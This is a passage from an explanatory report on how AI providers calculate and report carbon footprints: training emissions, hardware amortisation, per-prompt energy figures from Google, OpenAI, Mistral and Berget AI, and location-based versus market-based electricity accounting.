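| Count all of it for each model | 536 tonnes | 505 tonnes |
| Divide it equally | 284 tonnes | 253 tonnes |
| Leave it out | 33 tonnes | 2 tonnes |

Training the reasoning model appears to emit 17 times as much as training the other model if the base model is left out, but only 6 percent more if all of the base is included. Including the whole base is best for a customer who wants to know the emissions from creating one model, but anyone who adds the two footprints together will count the base's 503 tonnes twice. A provider that publishes a footprint for every product should therefore divide the base's emissions among the products or list them separately.

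The 33 tonnes come mostly from a stage in which the model repeatedly attempts problems and learns from those it gets right. Its attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and generating them took 87 percent of the energy used to adapt the larger base model into a reasoning model. This stage could grow quickly if developers train more models to work as agents, and a footprint that covers only pretraining would leave it out.

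A model can also learn from text that another model wrote. The Olmo total includes the emissions from producing such text, but it has no separate entry for training the models that wrote it. A provider that buys the text or generates it with a competitor's model would find those emissions very hard to determine.

### Spreading training over use

If training caused 15,000 tonnes of emissions, its share per response is 1.5 grams when spread over 10 billion responses and 0.15 grams over 100 billion. A provider that doesn't want to rely on a forecast of lifetime use can divide by the number of responses so far. The figure then starts very high and falls every month, even if the provider does nothing to cut emissions.

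Dividing training emissions by the number of responses also assigns the same 1.5 grams to a one-line reply and a long report. If the 10 billion responses average 400 tokens, training comes to 3.75 milligrams per token. A 10-token reply is then assigned 0.04 grams, and an agent that generates 100,000 tokens is assigned 375 grams. Dividing by tokens is fairer for a provider with many business customers, since a few of them may generate most of the text.

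Mistral's figure of 1.14 grams is marginal, meaning that it measures the emissions added by one more response and excludes training. That is useful to someone deciding whether to send a prompt, because the training has already happened. But it gives a poor idea of the service's total emissions. If training caused 95 percent of the 20,400 tonnes, Le Chat would have to give about 17 billion responses before training emissions averaged 1.14 grams per response.

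Reaching 17 billion queries could take longer than the model stays in use. Hugging Face's article cites an outside estimate of 4.2 million active users and assumes that each sends one query a day, or about 1.5 billion a year. At that rate, it would take 11 years. Real use could be much higher, particularly if businesses run the model in their own software. Still, a developer that replaces its models every year or two and has far fewer users than ChatGPT may well emit more by training them than by running them.

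### Counting the hardware

Leaving out equipment can make a large model look cleaner than a small one. Meta reported about 9,000 tonnes of training emissions for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. That is less than half of Mistral's total for a much smaller model, but Arcep points out that Meta counted only the electricity for the GPUs. Carbone 4 estimates that the full lifecycle figure would be 19,600 tonnes, almost the same as Mistral's.

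To estimate manufacturing emissions, providers can start from figures Nvidia published in 2025. Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kilograms of CO2e for a server board with eight H100 GPUs. Memory accounts for 42 percent, the GPUs and other chips for 25 percent and cooling parts for 18 percent. Nvidia puts a board with eight of the newer B200 GPUs at 2,274 kilograms. Both figures cover the stages from mining to final assembly, but not disposal or the electricity the boards use in operation.

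The provider then divides the emissions by the number of years the board is in service. The table gives the result per GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour, on the assumption that the GPUs run all the time.

| Board | Making it, per GPU | Four years of service | Six years of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 164 kg | 4.7 grams per GPU-hour | 3.1 grams per GPU-hour |
| Eight B200s | 284 kg | 8.1 grams per GPU-hour | 5.4 grams per GPU-hour |

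If the emissions from making the boards are spread over a four-year lifetime, a training run of 10 million H100 GPU-hours would account for 47 tonnes of them. Over six years, its share would be 31 tonnes. At their typical power, the boards would also use 7 gigawatt-hours of electricity during the run, which would add about 2,600 tonnes of emissions at the American grid's average carbon intensity. The choice between four and six years would therefore change the total by less than 1 percent.

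Making a B200 board causes more emissions than making an H100 board, but the B200 calculates faster. Nvidia puts the manufacturing emissions at 0.50 grams per exaflop (a billion billion calculations) for the B200 and 0.66 grams for the H100. Those figures match what you would get if the boards ran nonstop for four years at the highest speed on their datasheets. Real boards are slower and sometimes idle, so both figures are too low for a provider to use directly, although the B200 may still have lower manufacturing emissions per calculation.

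A server board is only part of the hardware used to train a model. In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) assessed a French model trained on a newer section of Jean Zay, the supercomputer that BLOOM's developers had used. Making the four H100s in each server emits 656 kilograms by Nvidia's figures, and making the rest of the server emits 1,400. Making the whole section, including storage, cooling and power equipment, emitted 2,169 tonnes. The GPUs caused 11 percent of that, so a provider that relied on Nvidia's sheet alone would miss most of the emissions from making the hardware.

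Training Lucie emitted 21.1 tonnes, including its share of the hardware's emissions. Manufacturing, refrigerant leaks and diesel for emergency generators together made up 46 percent of the supercomputer section's yearly emissions. The share is this high because French electricity is so clean. At the American grid's average carbon intensity, it would be about 5 percent.

On a clean grid, the servers' assumed lifespan matters too. Léobet and colleagues spread the emissions from making the servers over ten years, six of intensive use and four of lighter work, because Jean Zay's operator reuses its machines this way. Spread over six years, those emissions would bring Lucie's footprint to 23.6 tonnes, and over four years to 26.7. A commercial provider that replaces its GPUs after four years could justify the ten-year figure only if someone else kept using them.

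The Lucie study also has gaps. It leaves out failed runs, earlier experiments and the building, which is more than 50 years old. Its figures for cooling and power equipment come from an older assessment of the same supercomputer. The result is much more reliable for the final run than for the whole project.

### Data from suppliers

A provider that rents its computing power can't calculate most of a model's footprint alone. It has to ask the data-centre owner, the hardware makers and sometimes other AI developers for figures.

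| What the provider needs | Who has it | What it can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by its servers, including while idle | Cloud company or data-centre owner | Power readings from the GPUs, scaled up for other equipment |
| PUE during the training run | Data-centre owner | The owner's published average |
| Location, and emissions of the electricity | Cloud company and local utility | Average emissions of the national grid |
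| Number, type and planned life of the servers | Cloud company or data-centre owner | GPU-hours on the bill and an assumed life of four years |
| Emissions from making the equipment | Manufacturers | Published figures for similar products |
| Training emissions of any model it builds on | That model's developer | An estimate from the model's size and training data |

The Olmo team got some of this data and had to approximate the rest. Cirrascale, the company that hosts its main cluster in Texas, and the local utility, Austin Energy, provided a PUE of 1.2 and an intensity of 332 grams per kilowatt-hour. The researchers measured the GPUs' power themselves several times a second. For the other equipment, they used Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 rather than one from their own servers. If the true factor were 10 percent higher, the total would rise by about 400 tonnes, more than twice the estimate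 for making all the hardware.

They had less information on Frontier, the government supercomputer in Tennessee that generated the training data. They assumed 200 watts for each of its processors. Their result of 675 tonnes matches a calculation that uses the Texas figures for cooling, other equipment and grid emissions. The estimate is a reasonable stopgap, but the real total could be noticeably different.

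Some providers can't measure how much power their chips use. Hugging Face's article says that software can read the power use of Nvidia's GPUs, but that Google offered no such tool for its own AI chips, called TPUs. A developer that rents TPUs therefore depends on Google for their power use, the most basic figure in the calculation.

If the cloud company shares no emissions data, a provider can multiply its bill by an average for emissions per dollar. If it spends $50 million on computing and the average is 0.1 kilograms per dollar, the estimate is 5,000 tonnes. If a shortage of chips doubles the price the next year, the estimate doubles too, although the same servers are doing the same work. GPU-hours are a much better basis, and they usually appear on the same bill.

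Data has been harder to get from hardware makers. Mistral found no reliable inventory of the emissions from making its GPUs, so it had to approximate them. In its own account, *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, the consultancy Carbone 4 calls on Nvidia and others to be more open. Morrison and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that GPU makers do not disclose these impacts, overlooking Nvidia's sheets. They instead used a figure of 13 grams per GPU-hour over four years, almost three times what the H100 sheet implies. Their figure may be higher because it includes part of the server, since Jean Zay's figures for a GPU and its share of the server give about 15 grams over the same period.

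The EU's Code of Practice lets a provider omit its training energy when a supplier withholds the data. Omitting a figure has the same effect on a footprint as estimating it at zero, so a rough figure is nearly always better. The provider should say which numbers it measured and which it assumed, and calculate the total with a low and a high value for each assumption. It can also name the supplier that refused, though few providers will want to embarrass a company they depend on for computing power.

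## Calculating the footprint of a single prompt

A single prompt's footprint is easier to calculate than a whole model's, because providers usually leave training out. They measure the energy used by the machines that answer prompts and divide it by the number of prompts. In August 2025 Google published a detailed method for its Gemini assistant and reported 0.24 watt-hours and 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt. A month earlier, Mistral had reported 1.14 grams for a response from its assistant, 38 times as much. The two companies measured such different things that the gap doesn't show which assistant is cleaner.

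### What Google measures

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts by listing every model behind the Gemini app, including those that sort prompts and rank answers. Google's records show which machines ran each model and how long they sat idle, and power supply readings show how much electricity the machines drew. The researchers add up the energy over at least a day and divide it by the number of prompts.

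The calculation includes the energy used by accelerators (the GPUs or TPUs that run the model) and by the host machines' processors and memory. It also includes the energy used by idle machines kept ready for a breakdown or a surge in demand. Multiplying the total by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) adds the energy for cooling and power conversion.

Suppose Google assigns a machine to one model for a day. The machine draws 4 kilowatts on average, so it uses 96 kilowatt-hours, 8 of them while it waits for work. The site's PUE is 1.1, so overhead adds another 9.6. The accelerators take 70 percent of the remaining 88 kilowatt-hours and the host takes 30 percent. If the machine answers 440,000 prompts, the energy per prompt matches Google's published figures:

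| Part | Energy in a day | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 61.6 kWh | 0.14 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 26.4 kWh | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines | 8.0 kWh | 0.02 Wh |
| Data-centre overhead | 9.6 kWh | 0.02 Wh |
| **Total** | **105.6 kWh** | **0.24 Wh** |

The total leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the internet connection to the data centre.

The researchers calculate emissions by multiplying the energy by 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, Google's market-based average for 2024, which gives 0.023 grams. They then add 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware, for a total of about 0.03 grams.

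Google also published a much lower figure of 0.10 watt-hours to show what narrower methods miss. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, call it "an optimistic scenario at best" and attribute it to counting only active chips. However, the figure also covers only the most efficient tenth of data centres, to imitate a test on very busy machines. The average for active chips across Google's data centres is 0.14 watt-hours, so a provider could follow the narrow method honestly and still lower its result by more than a quarter through its choice of sites.

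The results of outside tests also depend on how busy the machines are. A real service processes many prompts together, which spreads the energy over more answers, whereas the AI Energy Score runs one prompt at a time. Elsworth and colleagues compare two tests of the same Llama model that measured roughly 0.3 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt.

### How Google chooses the median prompt

The 0.24 watt-hours is an average for one model, which Google doesn't name. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model and ranks the models from lowest to highest. It then adds up the models' prompts in that order until it reaches half of all prompts, and publishes the average for the model at that point.

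Suppose an assistant uses three models:

| Model | Share of prompts | Energy per prompt | Share of total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 0.10 Wh | 4% |
| Medium | 45% | 0.24 Wh | 12% |
| Reasoning | 15% | 5.00 Wh | 84% |

The median prompt goes to the medium model, so the provider publishes 0.24 watt-hours. The mean is 0.90 watt-hours, almost four times as high. If the reasoning model's energy use doubled, the published figure would stay the same. If a third of the medium model's prompts went to the small model instead, the published figure would fall to 0.10 watt-hours, but total energy use would drop by only about 2 percent.

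Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort the mean, by an amount that varies a lot over time. That is a fair reason if the aim is to tell someone who asks short questions how much energy one question uses. But only the mean, multiplied by the number of prompts, gives the service's total energy use.

The mean energy per query can be much higher than the median. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) modelled large AI services at Microsoft and estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query. They also estimated that a billion queries a day would take 0.7 gigawatt-hours, a mean of 0.7 watt-hours each. If a tenth of the queries were about 15 times longer, the daily total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and the long queries would use roughly 60 percent of it. The median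 would rise only slightly.

A median can also exaggerate progress. Google reports that the median prompt's energy use fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, and its emissions by a factor of 44. This implies figures of about 8 watt-hours and 1.4 grams for May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better models, including smaller ones trained to imitate larger ones. Some of it could come from a change in which model handles the median prompt, as in the example above.

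Google's 2026 environmental report still uses the May 2025 measurement of 0.24 watt-hours, according to Latitude Media, so the figure doesn't cover any model released since then. Google acknowledges in a footnote to *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* that nobody has independently verified the estimates.

### OpenAI's 0.34 watt-hours

Sam Altman gave OpenAI's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average query in a parenthesis in his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*. He compared it with what an oven uses "in a little over one second" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He didn't name the model, define an average query, mention cooling or idle machines, or give an emissions figure.

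If Altman's "average" is the mean, readers can multiply it by the number of prompts to estimate total energy use. Hugging Face's article on company disclosures does this with an outside estimate of 2.5 billion prompts a day and gets about 310 gigawatt-hours a year. If he meant a typical query, the real total could be several times higher.

The number is plausible for a short text query in 2025. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates roughly 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models at the time, and Microsoft's modelled median is almost the same. OpenAI seems to prefer the outside estimate. Its web page *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025, last updated June 2026) cites Epoch AI instead of Altman and says the company hasn't yet published energy benchmarks for models like GPT-4.

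### Why Mistral's figure is 38 times Google's

Mistral AI chose a 400-token response from its assistant, Le Chat, as its unit. The table compares its figure with Google's.

| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 0.03 grams | 1.14 grams |
| Unit | Median text prompt, length not given | 400-token response, prompt length not given |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not given |
| Electricity accounting | Market-based | Location-based |
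| Hardware manufacture | AI chips, host processors and memory | Servers and all other significant equipment |
| Model | Not named | Mistral Large 2, as far as the release shows |
| Training and users' devices | Left out | Left out |
| Outside review | None | Two consultancies |

Rounding explains a little of the gap, since Mistral's figure is about 35 times Google's unrounded 0.033 grams. Electricity accounting matters much more. Google's figure would be about 0.09 grams if it were calculated from the average emissions of local grids, and Mistral's would then be about 12 times as high.

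The gap could shrink further or widen depending on the length of the median Gemini response, which Google has not disclosed. If it is 200 tokens, Mistral's figure for a response of the same length would be about 0.57 grams, and if it is 800, about 2.3 grams.

The models probably also differ in size, though Google doesn't give the size of the model used for its median prompt. If impacts are proportional to size, as Mistral reports, a model a tenth as large as Mistral Large 2 would cause about 0.11 grams of emissions per response. That would be a real difference, but the smaller model might also give worse answers.

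Timing may matter as much as any of these. Google's median prompt caused about 1.4 grams of emissions in May 2024, more than Mistral's response, and Mistral released Large 2 two months later. A comparison in mid-2024 could have shown lower emissions for Mistral, even after crediting Google for its clean-power contracts.

Mistral doesn't give an energy figure, so readers can't separate these causes. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity at the American grid's average carbon intensity, the response would have used about 3 watt-hours. On the French grid it would have used more than 50, which is hard to believe for a short text. Part of the 1.14 grams comes from making the hardware, and Mistral doesn't give that share either.

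Google may well run the more efficient service, because it designs its own chips and has enough users to keep them busy. But the 38-fold gap between Gemini and Le Chat comes mostly from differences in accounting, timing and length, so it isn't a good reason for a customer to choose Gemini.

### How Luccioni graded the three companies

In Hugging Face's September 2025 article, Sasha Luccioni and Theo Alves da Costa gave Mistral a B, Google a B- and OpenAI a D. They stressed that the grades are subjective.

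Luccioni and Alves da Costa gave Mistral a B. They credited its lifecycle method, outside review and stated response length, but marked it down for omitting energy and total use. They praised Google for describing a new method well and for including idle machines and overhead, but marked it down for not explaining what a median prompt contains and for using market-based emissions. OpenAI got a D because it gave no method, and they wrote "vibes" in the space for its approach. They criticised all three companies for leaving out the number of prompts.

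The order of the top two is debatable. Mistral's figure is easier to trust because outsiders reviewed the study, but Google's is more useful for further calculations. Readers can apply a different grid's emissions to Google's 0.24 watt-hours, or subtract the energy used by idle machines to match another provider's boundary, but they can't do either with Mistral's release.

### Reasoning, images, video and agents

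Google's figure covers only text prompts, and the energy these use varies widely. In the AI Energy Score tests that Ebert and colleagues describe, some reasoning models used between 150 and 700 times as much energy as the models they were built from. Much of the increase came from longer output, as reasoning models produced 300 to 800 times as many tokens as their ordinary equivalents. Users may never see most of that text, so the length of the visible answer is a poor guide to the energy used.

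Ebert and colleagues also cite an outside estimate that a medium-length prompt to GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, uses 18 watt-hours, 53 times Altman's average. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, annual electricity use would be about 0.3 terawatt-hours by Altman's figure and about 16 by the GPT-5 estimate. Actual use is probably between the two, because ChatGPT answers many prompts without much reasoning, but OpenAI has published nothing that would narrow the range.

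Generating an image generally takes more energy than generating a short text. Open models used an average of about 2.9 watt-hours per image in tests that Luccioni and two co-authors published in 2024. Video takes far more. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that one open model used about 3.4 million joules, or 940 watt-hours, to generate a five-second clip, which equals the energy used by about 3,900 median Gemini prompts. Newer models and busier servers may use much less energy per clip. Providers have published no comparable figures for their own video tools, although media companies are interested. The BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify funded Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026).

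Agents cause a different problem, because one user instruction can lead to hundreds of model calls. Sustainable AI Group, which Luccioni co-founded, estimated in September 2026 that a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy one more than 100 times as much. At 27 times the energy per session, agents would account for half of a service's energy use if they made up one session in 28.

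The group measured more than 20 open models under realistic conditions, then matched closed models such as Claude and GPT to open ones with similar observed performance. For Gemini, it had to start from Google's disclosure. The absolute figures for closed models could be quite inaccurate, but the 27-fold ratio is more reliable because it compares sessions on the same model and depends mainly on how many tokens they contain.

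The group also found that the choice of model could change the energy used for the same task by a factor of more than 30, and that the most capable versions used nearly four times as much as the light ones. It found no meaningful link between a model's release date and its energy use. This appears to conflict with Google's 33-fold improvement, but both can be true if companies make small models more efficient while also releasing larger ones.

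According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company had published a comparison of its models' energy use. Price is only a rough substitute for this information, since the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in about a fifth of Sustainable AI Group's comparisons. The group's emissions figures also need careful reading, because its *CLEER Dashboard* assumes by default that power comes from on-site gas at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, almost seven times the intensity Google used.

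Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026), in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*, estimated the energy that open models would use on 2,157 long tasks from fields such as law, finance and coding. Dividing their totals by the number of tasks gives these averages:

| Model | Energy per task | Equivalent in median Gemini prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 11 Wh | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65 Wh | 270 |
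| Kimi K3 | 790 Wh | 3,300 |

Kimi K3 was the most accurate of the open models, at 57 percent, but DeepSeek V4 Flash scored within 4 percentage points of it using about a twelfth of the energy.

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they may be too high. They rely on EcoLogits, a tool that, according to Elsworth and colleagues, estimates at least 1.8 watt-hours for a 50-token reply, more than seven times Google's figure for its median prompt. On the other hand, Fowler and colleagues left out the energy for reading the input, which can be considerable when an agent works through long documents. Even if the figures were ten times too high, a task for Kimi K3 would still use as much energy as about 330 median Gemini prompts.

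An average that combines such tasks with quick questions describes neither accurately, so providers would do better to publish separate figures for short chats, reasoning, images, video and agents.

### A newer figure from a small provider

On 21 October 2026 Berget AI, a Swedish company that runs open models for other businesses, published a per-request emissions figure and the method behind it. Its *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) reports that a typical request to Kimi K3, with 5,000 input tokens and 387 output tokens, causes 0.38 grams of CO2e in Sweden and 3.2 grams in Texas on identical hardware. Both figures are location-based and include hardware manufacture but not training.

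The output is almost as long as Mistral's 400-token response, and Mistral's figure of 1.14 grams falls between the two results. The same model can therefore appear to emit much less or much more than Mistral's, depending on where it runs.

Location can't explain why Berget AI's Swedish figure is higher than Google's, because making the hardware alone accounts for about 0.34 grams of it, ten times Google's entire result. Kimi K3 may be a much larger model than the one behind Google's median prompt, 5,000 tokens is a long input, and a small provider may find it harder to keep its servers busy.

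Berget AI's figures are not quite consistent. The company puts the energy use at about 4 watt-hours in both places, which would cause 1.3 grams of emissions at the average intensity it gives for Texas. But it attributes 2.9 grams, or 90 percent of the Texan total, to electricity. The 4 watt-hours may exclude cooling, which the company expects to take much more energy in hot climates. That could explain much, but not all, of the difference. Because the company has published its code, outsiders can look for the cause of the remainder.

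### What a comparable figure would need

A provider could make its figure comparable with another's by publishing at least these facts:

- the model, its version and the dates of the measurement
- the type of task, and the numbers of input and output tokens, including reasoning that users don't see
- whether a "prompt" means one instruction from a user or one call to the model
- the mean as well as the median, and how it calculated both
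- the energy in watt-hours, divided into accelerators, hosts, idle machines and overhead
- the location-based emissions of the electricity, with the grid intensity it used
- the emissions from making the hardware, with the equipment covered and its assumed lifespan

A buyer could then adjust two figures to the same length, boundary and grid before comparing them. Quality would still need a separate test.

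The list leaves out training and the total number of prompts. Neither affects the emissions from one more prompt. The total is also the number that providers most want to keep from rivals. Luccioni and Alves da Costa are right that readers need the total to judge whether a service's emissions are rising, but a provider can publish a comparable per-prompt figure without it.

Berget AI already gives most of these facts for one typical request. Google's paper gives the energy breakdown and the grid intensity but omits the model's name, the token counts and the mean. Google could easily calculate the mean, because it already finds each model's average energy and number of prompts before picking the median.

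## Converting electricity into emissions

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has two methods for converting a provider's electricity use into emissions. The location-based method uses the local grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour, while the market-based method also counts the provider's purchases of clean power. For the largest AI companies, the two results differ by millions of tonnes.

### Certificates and contracts

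Electricity from gas plants and wind farms mixes on the grid, so a company can't choose which plant supplies it. It can buy renewable energy certificates, each of which represents one megawatt-hour of clean power produced by a generator somewhere. Heatmap's *The Obscure Philosophical Battle That Could Reshape the Clean Energy Economy* explains that the current rules, which date from 2015, require companies to report two figures: location-based emissions, calculated from the local grid's emissions rate, and market-based emissions, which take certificates into account. If a company uses 100 megawatt-hours in a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, its location-based emissions are 40 tonnes. If it buys 100 certificates from a solar farm, it can report market-based emissions of zero.

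Some companies get their certificates through a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy a plant's output for many years. The guaranteed income helps the developer borrow money to build the plant. Other companies buy certificates on the spot market, often from wind and solar farms that have operated for years and would keep running without the extra money. The 2015 rules treat all certificates alike, so a company that helped to build a new plant and one that bought cheap certificates from an old plant can both report zero emissions from electricity.

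How much fossil fuel a plant displaces also depends on its location. California already has plenty of solar power in the middle of the day, so another solar farm there displaces less than one in Wyoming, where coal still supplies much of the electricity. But a certificate from either state has the same effect on the company's market-based figure.

The choice of method can determine whether a company's reported emissions rise or fall. Suppose a company's electricity use grows from 10 terawatt-hours to 12 in a year, on grids that average 0.37 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and its certificates grow from 8 terawatt-hours to 11. Its location-based emissions rise from 3.7 million tonnes to 4.4 million, but its market-based emissions fall from 0.74 million to 0.37 million. Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* found a handful of data-centre companies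 whose emissions had fallen by some measures, but none could say unequivocally that it had cut them.

### Google's prompt at the grid average

Google's market-based figure for a median Gemini prompt is 0.03 grams of CO2e for 0.24 watt-hours. The table shows this figure recalculated with the average carbon intensity of the American grid.

| Emissions per kilowatt-hour | Electricity | Making the hardware | Total |
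|---|---|---|---|
| 94 grams (Google's market-based average for 2024) | 0.023 g | 0.010 g | 0.03 g |
| 369 grams (US grid average) | 0.089 g | 0.010 g | 0.10 g |

At the grid average, the electricity alone causes about 0.09 grams of emissions, three times the total that Google reports with some of the hardware included. It is almost four times Google's figure for electricity alone. That entire difference comes from Google's clean-power purchases, since the prompt uses the same energy in both rows.

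Google runs data centres in many countries, so the American average only approximates the carbon intensity of the electricity it uses. Google's company-wide figures suggest a slightly lower average. The headline emissions and carbon intensity reported by Latitude Media imply that Google used about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Better Data Center Project puts the location-based emissions from Google's purchased electricity at 15 million tonnes, which would then be roughly 340 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the electricity for a prompt would cause 0.08 grams of emissions.

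### How far apart the company totals are

The four largest publishers of corporate emissions inventories present their figures differently, so the table compares whole-company emissions for Meta and Amazon but only emissions from purchased electricity for Google and Microsoft.

| Company | What the figures cover | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | All reported emissions | 11.9 million tonnes | 21.7 million tonnes |
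| Google, 2025 | Purchased electricity | About 4 million tonnes (estimate) | 15 million tonnes |
| Microsoft, 2026 data sheet | Purchased electricity | – | 12 million tonnes |
| Amazon, 2025 | All reported emissions | 81 million tonnes | – |

A dash means that the comparison lacks a figure, though the company may have published one. The estimate for Google applies its 2024 market-based average of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour to the 44 terawatt-hours it appears to have used in 2025. The estimate will be too low if Google's clean-power purchases did not keep up with its growth.

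Meta's clean-power contracts cut 9.8 million tonnes, or 45 percent, from its location-based total. Google's location-based emissions from electricity alone are higher than the 14.5 million tonnes it reports as its headline total for the whole company, including its supply chain, because the headline counts electricity by the market-based method. A journalist who compared Google's headline total with Meta's location-based total would conclude that Meta emits 50 percent more, even though the two totals count electricity differently.

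### Matching clean power by the hour

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has proposed stricter rules for the market-based method. Under a draft its working group finished in June 2025, a certificate would count only if the plant generated the power in the same hour and grid region in which the company used electricity. A company could no longer use solar certificates to cover electricity it used at night, or certificates from Texas wind farms to cover a factory in Maine.

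Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours evenly over a day, about 4.2 an hour, on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. It buys 100 megawatt-hours from a solar farm that generates them in eight hours, at 12.5 an hour. During those eight hours the data centre uses only 33.3 megawatt-hours, so two thirds of the solar power is surplus. In the other 16 hours it uses 66.7 megawatt-hours while the solar farm generates nothing.

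| Rule | Electricity without matching clean power | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Market-based, annual matching | 0 MWh | 0 tonnes |
| Market-based, hourly matching | 66.7 MWh | 26.7 tonnes |
| Market-based, hourly matching, solar farm on another grid | 100 MWh | 40 tonnes |
| Location-based | Certificates don't count | 40 tonnes |

Buying more solar power from the same farm would not lower the 26.7 tonnes. If the company instead added 40 megawatt-hours from a wind farm that ran steadily all day, 26.7 megawatt-hours of that would fall in the hours without sun, and the reported emissions would drop to 16 tonnes. The company could also pay for batteries or move some of its computing to the daytime. Data centres draw power around the clock, so the new rule could sharply raise the market-based figure of a provider that relies mainly on solar certificates.

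The 26.7 tonnes are still an accounting result, not a measurement of the company's effect on the climate. The surplus solar power goes to other customers on the grid and may let a gas plant there burn less fuel.

### Who supports the change and who opposes it

Google is the proposal's biggest corporate defender, and Microsoft also supports it, according to Heatmap. Killian Daly, who runs EnergyTag, a non-profit that campaigns for hourly matching, argues that hourly accounting would reflect how a power system works. Wilson Ricks, a Princeton engineer in the working group, probably makes the best case for the change. He argues that companies now buy mostly solar certificates because they are cheap, but solar power can't clean up a grid by itself. An hourly rule would give companies a reason to pay for storage, geothermal plants and other sources that work at night.

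Google also has an interest in the outcome. It has aimed since 2020 to match its electricity use hour by hour, so the rule would reward purchases it was already planning.

Meta and Amazon want the protocol to recognise the emissions that a purchase avoids, wherever the plant is. Suppose a megawatt-hour of new solar power avoids 0.1 tonnes of emissions in a region with plenty of solar already and 0.8 tonnes in a coal-heavy one. A company with location-based emissions of 40 tonnes could subtract 10 tonnes by buying 100 megawatt-hours in the first region, or all 40 by buying 50 megawatt-hours in the second. This would direct money to the places where it cuts emissions most, including poorer countries that struggle to finance clean power.

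This method is weak because it relies on an estimate of what would have happened without the purchase. Gavin McCormick, who runs the electricity-data non-profit WattTime and supports the method, points out that power plants produce data every five minutes, far more than exists for the forests behind many carbon offsets. Ricks replies that no amount of data lets anyone observe what would have happened if the company hadn't bought the power. He thinks such estimates could have a place in company reports, but that companies could easily abuse them.

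Opponents also say that hourly matching would cost too much. The Clean Energy Buyers Association, a trade group, called it "inefficient and infeasible for most buyers", and WattTime calculated that emissions could rise if companies responded by cutting their purchases of clean power. A chain such as Starbucks would need small amounts of power in many grid regions, which makes long contracts impractical. The draft would let smaller companies keep annual matching and would exempt some existing contracts. The cost objection is much weaker for AI providers, because a single large data centre uses enough electricity to justify a long contract on its own grid.

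Michael Gillenwater, who directs the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, a training and research non-profit, would have companies publish location-based emissions in their inventory and describe the effects of their clean-power purchases in a separate statement. This may be the best solution for readers of AI footprints, because they could see what the company's electricity emitted before deciding how much credit its purchases deserve. But the public might not understand why a company had two numbers. Matthew Brander, a carbon-accounting researcher at the University of Edinburgh and a member of the working group, complained that the draft had no guidance on interpreting the figures.

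The 2015 rules still apply in December 2026. The draft was due to go to public consultation in late 2025, after which the working group could revise it and consult again. At that time, completion was expected no earlier than the end of 2027. The final rules could affect both compulsory and voluntary reports, because California and the EU both draw on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

Promises to use clean power are still hard to compare. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reports that negotiators at the COP31 climate talks in November 2026 launched a voluntary pledge to run the world's data centres on clean energy and be more open about their emissions. Two companies could both say they had met such a pledge, one by buying solar certificates to cover its annual electricity use and the other by using clean power in every hour.

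### Gas plants built for data centres

Certificates apply only to purchased electricity, so they can't reduce the emissions of a gas turbine that a company runs itself. This matters more each year. Better Data Center Project has identified 177 gigawatts of gas capacity that developers plan to build specifically for American data centres. It expects that by 2032 renewables will supply less than 20 percent of the energy from the dedicated power projects currently proposed.

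For Anthropic's contracted sites, the group estimates that a quarter of the power will come from on-site gas plants. Simple-cycle turbines and engines make up 80 percent of that gas capacity, and they emit more per unit of electricity than modern combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's exhaust heat to generate more power.

Suppose a data centre uses 1 terawatt-hour a year. The table uses the American average for grid power and 640 grams per kilowatt-hour for on-site gas, the default in Sustainable AI Group's dashboard.

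| Source of the electricity | Emissions before certificates | Emissions after buying certificates for 1 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| The grid | 369,000 tonnes, Scope 2 | 0 |
| Turbines that the company runs | 640,000 tonnes, Scope 1 | 640,000 tonnes |
| Turbines that a power company runs on the site | 640,000 tonnes, Scope 2 | Possibly 0 under the 2015 rules |

If the company moves from the grid to its own turbines, its Scope 2 emissions fall to zero while its Scope 1 emissions rise by 640,000 tonnes. Looking only at Scope 2 would make the company seem cleaner. The market-based total would rise from zero to 640,000 tonnes, although the turbines emit 271,000 tonnes more than average grid power would. The combined location-based total for Scopes 1 and 2 gives the fairest picture of the change.

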